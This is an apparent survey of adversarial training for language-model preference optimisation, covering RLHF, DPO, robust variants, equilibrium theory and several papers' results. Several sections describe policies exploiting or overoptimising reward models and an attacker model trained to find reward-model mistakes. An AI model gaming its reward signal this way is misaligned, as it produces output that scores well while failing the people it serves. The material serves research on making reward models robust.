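# Adversarial training for preference optimisation under distribution shift: methods, equilibrium guarantees and instability

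## Preference data, distribution shift and what an equilibrium guarantee would say

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons rather than correct answers. Developers collect judgements of which of two answers is better, then adjust the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely. It is a standard step in turning a model that has only learned to continue text into a chatbot.

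Preference judgements come from particular people, or from another model, and concern answers collected at a particular time. Some of the judgements are mistaken. Training then changes the model's answers, and release brings new users, so the data the model is used on differs from the data it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can make a model perform badly even when its training metrics show no problem.

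Adversarial methods address distribution shift by adding an opponent to the training. The opponent might be a second network that learns to expose the model's weaknesses, or a rule that puts more weight on the examples where the model does worst. Training then becomes a two-player game, which may or may not settle. An equilibrium guarantee is a proof that the game has a resting point, or that a stated procedure reaches it. Some researchers complain that adversarial methods for language models lack such proofs and that their training can cycle without settling.

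### From one comparison to a trained model

The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. For example, the prompt might be a long forum post with a request for a summary. A labeller might pick response A, which gives the poster's problem and question in two sentences, over response B, which leaves out the question.

Learning from such choices takes a model of how they come about, and most of this field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeller picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

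$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from many pairs. Its training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the margin between them is 1.0, the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller picked B, the margin would be −1.0 and the loss 1.31. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give exactly the same results.

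Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

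The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The reward model was trained on responses like the reference policy's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty keeps the policy close enough to those responses for the scores to remain accurate.

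This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If A and B were the only possible responses and the reference policy gave each a probability of one half, the best policy would pick A 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and favour A by about 22,000 to one with $\beta = 0.1$. A weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy therefore turns a modest difference in scores into near-certainty, whether or not the difference is real.

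Rafael Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward model's scores. The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

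$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −38. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the policy gives A −37 and B −45. A has gained 3 and B has lost 7, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 7) = 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31.

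The loss would also be 0.31 if the policy gave A a log-probability of −45 and B one of −53. Response A would then be about 150 times less likely than before training. DPO constrains little besides the gap between the two responses, so probability can move from both of them to responses that no labeller saw.

### Three ways the data stop fitting

The policy's own drift is the best-studied of these. Suppose labellers mostly preferred the longer of two summaries because it happened to be more complete. A reward model may then learn length as a cue, an example also given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The cue works well enough on summaries of ordinary length, but training for reward pushes the policy towards summaries longer than any in the data, and the scores keep rising. In the usual course of this overoptimisation, which Thomas Coste and colleagues describe in *Reward Model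 Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the true reward improves for a while and then often falls, while the learned reward continues to increase.

Collecting more of the same preference data may not solve the problem of distribution shift. Ackermann and colleagues show that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the original responses, because a reward model of limited size cannot reproduce human judgement exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data, which is generally not the best approximation for the policy's new responses.

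Developers can address distribution shift by sampling responses from the current policy, having people compare them, and retraining the reward model. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), where a trusted "gold" reward model replaced human labellers, overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though the gains began to level off after three. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) provides theoretical support. Its error bound contains a term for the mismatch between the labelled responses and the policy's responses, and labelling responses closer to the policy's reduces that term. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that pairs sampled from the policy itself did not always help DPO, and that pairs from a more distant distribution could improve performance. The diversity and quality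 of the responses also mattered.

New labels are expensive and slow to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be relatively likely to produce, and retrain the reward model on the reweighted data. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% under ordinary RLHF to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights, because the experiments raise them to the power 0.001 to limit their variation. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely therefore still keeps about 90% of its weight. In a separate single run, changing only the reference for the KL penalty, from the original policy to the latest one, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

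Drift does not always make a reward unreliable. The experiments in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model that estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and all 25,600 answers in a training run could be checked against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so on average the judge never overrated the policy's answers. The judge also kept a low calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This was a short run of a small model on questions with known answers, and most conversation has no answer key. For ordinary preference training, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring calibration alongside the KL penalty, accuracy on held-out pairs, the log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses, and examples with extreme rewards.

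Users change too, and fresh labels from the same labellers don't address that. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the training population mostly favours one kind of completion and the deployment population favours another. For example, labellers may like a detailed answer that the eventual users find long-winded. Developers usually respond by collecting labels from the people who will use the system, where they can reach them, and by testing on data from other sources before release.

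Such tests can reveal problems that a held-out sample of the training data would miss. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others in the same broad category, such as helpfulness, with different prompts, response styles and annotators. One reward model, built on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from a smaller model. It beat the smaller model by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but fell 2.61 points behind it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The larger model's training already included the paper's proposed remedy, a penalty that keeps the network's internal activations close to those it had before reward training. The penalty involves no opponent, and it was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with other training methods.

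The same study also contains the remaining shift, since its labels came from a weaker model and some were wrong. People also make mistakes when they tire, lack expertise, or take a fluent answer for a true one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes standard practice, which includes expert labels and fact-checking for fluent errors, and calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift.

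The harm done by wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose that labellers would pick A over B with probability 0.73, and that one label in five then flips at random. The observed share of votes for A falls to 0.64, and a reward model that fits it perfectly learns a margin of 0.57 instead of the true 1.0. The model still ranks A above B, but with less confidence. A loss function can correct for this if the developer knows the flip rate, and Xu and colleagues mention a method by Chowdhury and colleagues that makes this assumption. Systematic errors are worse. If labellers reliably reward fluent nonsense, the model learns the wrong order, and more data of the same kind reinforces the error. When a model labels its own responses, such errors can also compound over successive rounds of training. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)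 aims to limit this effect.

### The min-max objective and its two equilibria

All of these remedies depend on something developers may lack, such as new labels, access to future users or a known error rate. An adversarial method replaces the missing knowledge with a set of possibilities. In distributionally robust optimisation the developer chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, usually all the distributions within a stated distance of the observed data, and trains the policy for the worst of them:

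$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $z$ for a preference pair and $\ell$ for a loss such as DPO's. The opponent picks $P$. In other methods it picks a reward model or a group of users, but one side still tries to lower a quantity that the other tries to raise.

A small invented game shows what can go wrong. The policy gives either short or long answers, the opponent picks the users, and the entries are the policy's losses.

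| | Users who like short answers | Users who like long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Long answers | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. Writing $f(\theta,P)$ for the expected loss, the condition is

$$f(\theta^*,P) \le f(\theta^*,P^*) \le f(\theta,P^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } P.$$

No cell of the table meets this condition. If the policy gives short answers, the opponent switches to users who like long ones. The policy then switches to long answers, the opponent switches to users who like short ones, and the cycle repeats.

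In a Stackelberg equilibrium one side moves first. The leader makes the choice that turns out best once the follower has responded as well as it can:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P} f(\theta,P), \qquad P^* \in \arg\max_{P} f(\theta^*,P).$$

If the policy commits first, its worst-case loss is 1.0 with short answers and 0.8 with long ones, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is long answers against users who like short ones. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a policy that knew it would face those users would do better with short answers. The table has no Nash equilibrium. If the opponent had to commit first instead, it could force a loss of at most 0.3 on the policy.

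The difference disappears once both sides can randomise. If the policy gives short answers 5 times in 13 and the opponent picks users who like short answers 7 times in 13, the expected loss is 0.57 whoever commits first, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide whenever the min-max and the max-min have the same value. Minimax theorems, of which John von Neumann's is the most famous, give conditions under which the two values are equal.

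A language model randomises over its responses, but this does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium, because training adjusts the network's parameters and the loss is not a convex function of them. (A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips in which a search could get stuck.) According to *Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PL Condition* (2023), most min-max problems in machine learning lack the convenient shape on both sides (convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player), which makes finding either kind of equilibrium impractical. Researchers therefore often settle for local equilibria, where no small change improves the policy.

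The right equilibrium to target depends on whether the players move in sequence or simultaneously. Deployment looks like a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader, because the developer fixes the model before users arrive. Training two networks side by side looks more like a simultaneous game, for which the natural target is a Nash equilibrium.

"Balance" has an unrelated meaning in the DPO literature. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a loss balanced when its derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses cancel on average. This definition involves no second player. DPO's loss is not balanced in this sense. In the worked pair above, the derivative for B after training is about 3,000 times as large as the one for A. The two derivatives are equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities,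 so the finding depends on the scale. The paper argues that the imbalance makes DPO more sensitive to distribution shift, which may be right.

### Four claims that pass as guarantees

Papers on adversarial training use the word "guarantee" for at least four different results. The weakest is that an equilibrium exists. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) that a Stackelberg equilibrium always exists when the loss is continuous, however irregular, and both sides choose from closed, bounded sets. A Nash equilibrium can fail to exist under the same conditions. Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, extend the existence result to games in which the follower's options depend on the leader's choice, provided that the constraints meet certain convexity conditions. Proving that an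 equilibrium exists does not show how to find it, and Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan also note that the search is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

A proof that an algorithm reaches the equilibrium is much more useful, but how useful depends on its assumptions. In the table above, alternating best responses never settle at the Stackelberg equilibrium, although it exists. Convergence proofs rule out such loops by assumption, for example by requiring a loss with suitable curvature or a starting point already close to the solution. The convergence theorem of Chu and colleagues requires both. One should also check whether the experiments used the same algorithm as the theorem.

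Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their robust policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate common in statistics. The proof covers log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of fixed features, so it does not cover language models. It also assumes that the solver, whichever is used, succeeds in optimising the robust loss.

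The last kind of result bounds the harm from a shift of stated size. The loss $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ never changes by more than the margin does, so if a shift lowers margins by 0.3 on average, the average loss rises by at most 0.3. For the worked pair, a 0.3 drop in the margin raises the loss by 0.09, from 0.31 to 0.40. Other bounds concern regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the distribution it faces. Chu and colleagues state a regret bound of $2\epsilon$ for shifts of size up to $\epsilon$. Bounds of this sort describe the exact solution of the min-max problem, so they apply to a trained model only to the extent that training came close to that solution. They don't cover larger shifts, and we can't determine the size of next year's shift from this year's data.

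Chu and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game between a policy and a worst-case distribution of margins. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they write that adversarial methods often lack equilibrium guarantees and can cycle, citing Adversarial Preference Optimization, which trains a reward model against the policy, and Dr. DPO, which computes a worst-case weighting of the training pairs by formula. Their experiments compare with neither method. The baselines are DPO on a small set of human labels, an iterated form of DPO, and a self-labelling method without an opponent, so the results are no evidence that either cited method cycles. In a later version, they drop the sentence and both citations but still fault a different Stackelberg method for having no proof of convergence.

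Xu and colleagues make parts of the same complaint. They describe alternating gradient updates as unstable and impractical for min-max problems at the scale of language models, and they say that Dr. DPO lacks theoretical guarantees. But the risk of cycling differs between the two methods in the original complaint. Adversarial Preference Optimization updates two networks in turn, so each can undo the other's progress. Dr. DPO solves the opponent's side with a formula, which leaves only one player to train.

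## A reward model trained against the language model

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) retrain the reward model as the policy changes, without collecting new human comparisons. They instead use a set of high-quality answers, which they call golden. The reward model learns to score golden answers above the policy's latest responses, and the policy then learns to produce responses that score higher.

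The design follows generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method best known for producing images. A GAN trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them apart from real ones. Here, the policy is the generator and the reward model is the discriminator. GANs have a reputation for unstable training.

### The objective and the two updates

Both players act on the gap between two average scores, one for the policy's responses and one for the golden answers:

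$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim P_{\text{gold}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})<\eta_1,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_r)<\eta_2.$$

The limit $\eta_1$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, as in RLHF. The limit $\eta_2$ keeps $Q_r$, the preference probabilities implied by the reward model's scores, close to $P$, the probabilities with which people prefer one response to another. Without this second limit, the reward model could stop reflecting human preferences and learn only to recognise golden answers.

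In practice, Cheng and colleagues replace the limit on the reward model with a penalty. Up to a constant, the distance from $P$ to $Q_r$ equals the usual reward-model loss on human-labelled pairs, so the reward model minimises a sum of two familiar losses:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{gold}})-r(x,y_{\pi})\big)\big]\;-\;\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

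The first term compares golden answers with fresh responses $y_\pi$ from the policy, and the second uses the original human pairs. Suppose the golden summary of a forum post scores 2.0 and the policy's summary scores 1.2. The margin is 0.8 and the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the policy then learns to write summaries that score 1.9, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.64. To reduce the loss again, the reward model has to detect some other difference between the two summaries.

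The policy and the reward model take turns training, each for one epoch (a full pass over its data) while the other stays fixed. The policy can be trained with any standard method. In the experiments, it generated four responses to each prompt and the reward model scored them. Cheng and colleagues then trained the policy on the scored responses using rejection sampling, which fine-tunes it on the best-scoring response, RRHF, which uses a ranking loss to make higher-scoring responses more likely than lower-scoring ones, or DPO.

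### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

The experiments used human-labelled preference pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Cheng and colleagues set aside 20,000 prompts for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy. They could not afford to have people write golden answers, so they had GPT-4 write them instead. About 5,000 requests failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules, so they used stock refusals for those. Where GPT-4 gave only a curt refusal, they asked it for a reason. For 1,700 prompts that still had no reply, they used the preferred response from the original dataset. The policies were two seven-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca's data.

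The table gives the calibration errors of Cheng and colleagues' reward models and their accuracy on held-out human comparisons. For the rows marked "continued" and "extra training", they kept training an existing reward model. They trained the others from the same base model. The rounds shown used responses from the Alpaca policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
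| Adversarial, round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| Extra training without golden answers | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Round 1 without the human-pair term | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Round 1 with the raw score gap as the loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| Continued, round 1 | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Continued, round 2 | 63.61% | 0.087 |
| Continued, round 3 | 64.23% | 0.093 |

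The better reward model also produced a better policy. DPO with the ordinary reward model beat the Llama 2 model it started from in 68.86% of comparisons, and DPO with the adversarial reward model beat it in 74.22%. Losses barely changed, from 14.90% to 14.87%, so almost all the extra wins replaced ties. With RRHF, the win rate rose from 62.77% to 69.64%. With rejection sampling, it rose only from 35.78% to 36.43%, and the loss rate rose by about as much.

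GPT-4 judged these comparisons and had also written most of the golden answers, so a policy that picked up its style may have had an advantage. Two other evaluations give the gain some independent support. The average score from a separate reward model, trained on the whole human-labelled dataset, rose from 1.92 to 2.09 when DPO used the adversarial reward model. Cheng and colleagues also report that human annotators favoured the adversarial versions when comparing responses to 100 prompts.

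### How much of the gain comes from adapting to the policy

The reward model's accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points over three rounds, including 3.7 points in the first. The policy's responses in that round came from the starting model, before any preference training, so the reward model could learn what Alpaca's responses look like but had no drift to adapt to yet. The second and third rounds added 0.3 and 0.5 points. These later gains may be noise, because an accuracy near 67% on about 4,700 test pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points, although comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than that figure suggests.

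The DPO result also comes from a single round, in which the reward model trained once against the starting model and the policy then trained once against that reward model. The rise to 74.22% is therefore evidence that the method builds a better reward model at the outset, but it is little evidence of how the game would develop over repeated rounds.

The test is also a poor measure of adaptation, because its pairs contain the dataset's original responses. A reward model could become much better at judging the policy's new responses without any change in this accuracy. Measuring that improvement would require human comparisons of responses from the later policies.

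The ordinary reward model also never saw the golden answers. Further training without them raised accuracy only to 63.53%, so the golden pairs matter. But each golden pair contains a GPT-4 answer and a fresh response from the policy, and the experiment removed both. A useful control would pair the golden answers with a fixed set of old responses in every round. If it did as well, most of the benefit would come from GPT-4's answers.

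Cheng and colleagues argue that the game makes better use of the golden answers than direct imitation does. The Llama 2 model fine-tuned on those answers scored 2.31 with an evaluation reward model, against 2.63 for adversarial DPO. But DPO with the ordinary reward model scored 2.45 without using any golden answers, so the comparison mostly shows that DPO beats imitation here. Cheng and colleagues did not test imitation followed by DPO.

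The best evidence for adaptation comes from rejection sampling, the only method run for three rounds. The adversarial version's lead over the ordinary one grew from round to round, as one would expect if updating the reward model helped. But a better reward model that never changed could also produce a growing lead, since every round of policy training would benefit from it.

### Instability over several rounds

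Without the term for human pairs, the reward model's accuracy fell to 56.58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and its calibration error rose to 0.167. Cheng and colleagues found this model too poor to train a policy with. GPT-4's answers differ from a small model's in many ways unrelated to helpfulness, and a reward model trained only to separate them can use any of those differences.

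Continuing to train one reward model from round to round, instead of starting afresh, caused a slower failure. The second round produced the best policy of any version tested, but policy training failed in the third. Accuracy was slightly higher in the third round than in the first, so it did not reveal the problem, but calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.093. Poor calibration probably did not cause the failure, because rejection sampling uses only the order of the scores, and overconfidence alone would not change which response it picks. The rising error more likely reflects the reward model overfitting to the golden pairs.

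Starting afresh avoided the failure for three rounds of rejection sampling, but this is a mild test. Judging by the win rates, rejection sampling changed the policy less than DPO or RRHF did, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the reward model. Cheng and colleagues lacked the computing power to run DPO and RRHF for more than one round, and they did not try online reinforcement learning. These results do not show whether the method is stable under stronger optimisation.

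Training that alternates between updating a reward model and a policy can collapse even without an adversarial objective, though such an objective may make matters worse. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates these updates but trains the reward model on new preference judgements from a simulator. Earlier online algorithms of this kind improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. The paper's own algorithm avoided the collapse with a modification called an "affirmative nudge", while other remedies reduced performance.

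Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, give the most detailed recent picture of such training. They drop the human pairs and use the contrast between reference answers and fresh samples as the only source of reward. A second language model, the judge, reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. This probability is the policy's reward. It is close to the version that failed for Cheng and colleagues, but with newer and often much larger judges, and with several devices to keep the two sides in step:

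- The judge skips an update when its recent accuracy is above a threshold, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. A cap on consecutive skips keeps it from falling out of date.
- In the hardest experiment, a replay buffer mixes the policy's past answers into the judge's training, so that the judge does not forget earlier tricks.
- In the same experiment, a slowly moving average of the judge's weights computes the reward, which smooths out sudden changes.

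On tasks with a known answer, this method worked about as well as an exact checker. The policy learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 94.9% accuracy, against 93.8% when the checker supplied the reward. With the smallest judge, accuracy reached only 86.1%. Bou and colleagues also trained for longer than they did with the checker, because the judge has to learn the reward during training.

In the hardest experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for US health research grants from their titles alone. Even with all three devices, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, and the quality of the abstracts fluctuated, but the judge's accuracy on old abstracts stayed high throughout. This is consistent with a policy that kept finding new ways to resemble the reference abstracts. If the two models had been cycling through the same strategies, the judge should have repeatedly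 failed to detect ones it had already learned to recognise. The results improved overall. By the end, five AI evaluators mistook the real abstract for the fake one in 35% of comparisons, up from at most 4% before training. For human scientists, the figure rose from 44% to 55%.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Bou and colleagues also compare a judge that adapts with one that does not. The task was to write research abstracts that resemble a set of biomedical ones. With a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the policy's reward rose steadily while its output collapsed, until 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With an adapting judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early dip. This is good evidence that adaptation can prevent overoptimisation, but the judges were also different models, and the frozen one gave a yes-or-no verdict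 on a pair of abstracts while the adapting one gave a probability for a single abstract.

Their results from imitation, or fine-tuning directly on the reference answers, are mixed. Accuracy was 0.5% on multiplication, where the policy needs to reason before it answers. On converting a text notation for molecules into chemical formulas, it was 94.5%, well above the 81.6% that the best judge achieved. Fine-tuning on reference answers can therefore work better than using them in an adversarial game.

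### Why no equilibrium theorem applies

The objective of Cheng and colleagues resembles that of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant with better theoretical properties. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. As Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, set out, it equals the largest gap in average score that a discriminator can produce, provided that the discriminator is 1-Lipschitz:

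$$W_1(P,Q)=\max_{\|D\|_{\text{Lip}}\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[D]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[D].$$

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model has no such bound, so their objective is not a Wasserstein distance.

Without this bound, the reward model may have no best choice, and the game would then have no equilibrium. Suppose the golden summary scores 2.0 and the policy's summary scores 1.2. The reward model can improve its objective by raising the golden score to 20, then to 200, and so on without end. The limit $\eta_2$ would prevent this if it covered every pair of responses, but in training it covers only the original human pairs, which contain neither summary. The policy could close the gap by copying the golden answers exactly, but the limit on its distance from the reference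 policy generally rules that out.

A Lipschitz bound would solve the problem in an idealised game where the policy could be any distribution within its KL limit and the reward model could be any 1-Lipschitz function that fits the human pairs. The objective is linear in each player's choice, and mixing two permitted choices gives another permitted choice. A minimax theorem would then guarantee a Nash equilibrium, at least with responses of limited length. In practice, both players are neural networks, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs, so the theorem does not apply.

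Farnia and Ozdaglar give an example in which the difference matters. The data follow a bell curve that is wider than any the generator can produce, and the discriminator is 1-Lipschitz. The best discriminator gives higher scores to points further from the centre, because real data are more spread out. The generator's best response is to shift all its output far to one side, and the discriminator then has to change. They prove that no pair of choices is stable, so this game has no Nash equilibrium, though a similar game with a narrower bell curve does have one. A policy tied to its reference model is in a comparable position, since it usually cannot reproduce the golden answers either.

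They also tested three types of image-generating GAN. They trained each on two datasets for 200,000 steps, then froze the discriminator and continued to train the generator alone. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss further. In all six cases, the loss fell quickly and the images deteriorated, so successful training had evidently not reached a Nash equilibrium. The images stayed good only while both networks kept training. Overoptimising against a fixed reward model leads to a similar decline.

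For stability, the method also departs from its stated objective by training the reward model to minimise the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ instead of using the raw gap in scores. Widening the gap from 5 to 6 improves the stated objective as much as widening it from 0 to 1, but it lowers the logistic loss by only 0.004, compared with 0.38. This reduces the incentive to inflate scores, and in practice the raw gap gave lower accuracy and twice the calibration error. However, the policy still trains on a reward or on DPO's loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and theorems about two players who share one objective no longer apply.

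If the developers confined both networks' weights to a closed, bounded range and kept the original objective, a result of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan would guarantee that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, but not that alternating epochs reach it.

Bou and colleagues do not prove convergence either, but they cite a result by Damani and colleagues that identifies the optimal policy. For each answer, an optimal judge outputs $p_{\text{ref}}/(p_{\text{ref}}+p_\pi)$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_\pi$ are the answer's probabilities under the reference distribution and the policy. Maximising the average output is equivalent to minimising a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions. The optimal policy therefore matches the reference distribution exactly, and the judge can then do no better than chance. However, the result assumes an optimal judge at every step, and the rule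 that skips updates is designed to keep the judge from becoming too good.

### Training on responses built to mislead the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacker, separate from the policy, solely to find the reward model's mistakes. In their method, Adv-RM, the attacker is a language model rewarded for responses that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly, on the theory that such a disagreement usually means the target is wrong.

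They checked this theory with a trusted "gold" reward model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the attacker's responses (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a good sign of a poor response only when it is large. This favours using it to find training examples over the more common approach of penalising it throughout policy training.

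The attacks succeeded against three large reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark. Human annotators judged the higher-scoring response to be worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. AI judges sometimes missed the problem. For one reward model, Llama 405B judged the higher-scoring response to be worse in only 24% of cases, compared with 83% for the human annotators.

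To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original human data, each marking an ordinary response as better than one of the attacker's. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked, and then trained the actual policy against the fixed reward model. Because they did not alternate between updating this policy and updating the reward model, the two cannot cycle.

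The main benefit was that an eight-billion-parameter policy continued to improve on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than the best from ordinary training. A developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment would therefore lose little, but finding that moment requires a reliable measure of quality. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, rose from 83.29 to 83.99, with gains on hard chat questions and reasoning and slight declines on easy chat questions and safety.

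Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in the attacker's outputs. The method also takes three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF (672 A100 hours against 224), because each of its two rounds includes training an attacker and a new reward model.

Later work supports the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training for reward models, then used those reward models to train Llama policies with three and eight billion parameters. These policies drifted less from their starting point than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and an AI judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training reduced the drift further, but the judge's preferences did not differ significantly from those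 at a medium setting.

Bukharin and colleagues prove no theorem. Their attacker eventually stopped finding successful attacks, but this does not establish an equilibrium, because an attacker with a different starting model or training budget might still succeed. The search also misses any mistake that both reward models share, as they point out. And since the reward model stops learning before policy training begins, a policy that drifts far enough can still exploit errors that the attacker missed.

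### Two language models with opposite preferences

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Online Preference Optimization via Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reward model with a second language model. They are concerned that when a policy generates its own preference data, its judgements can drift away from people's. Both language models start from the same fine-tuned model. The protagonist learns to prefer the better response in each pair, the adversary learns to prefer the worse one, and each model's reward is the negative of the other's.

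The protagonist and the adversary train in turn with a loss much like DPO's. While one trains, the other is frozen and its probabilities determine each pair's weight, which depends on how differently the two models treat the pair. Wang and colleagues clip the weights to a limited range because they found that training could otherwise converge slowly or not at all. The method needs no new labels, and they report that it cut the time for an update from months to one week.

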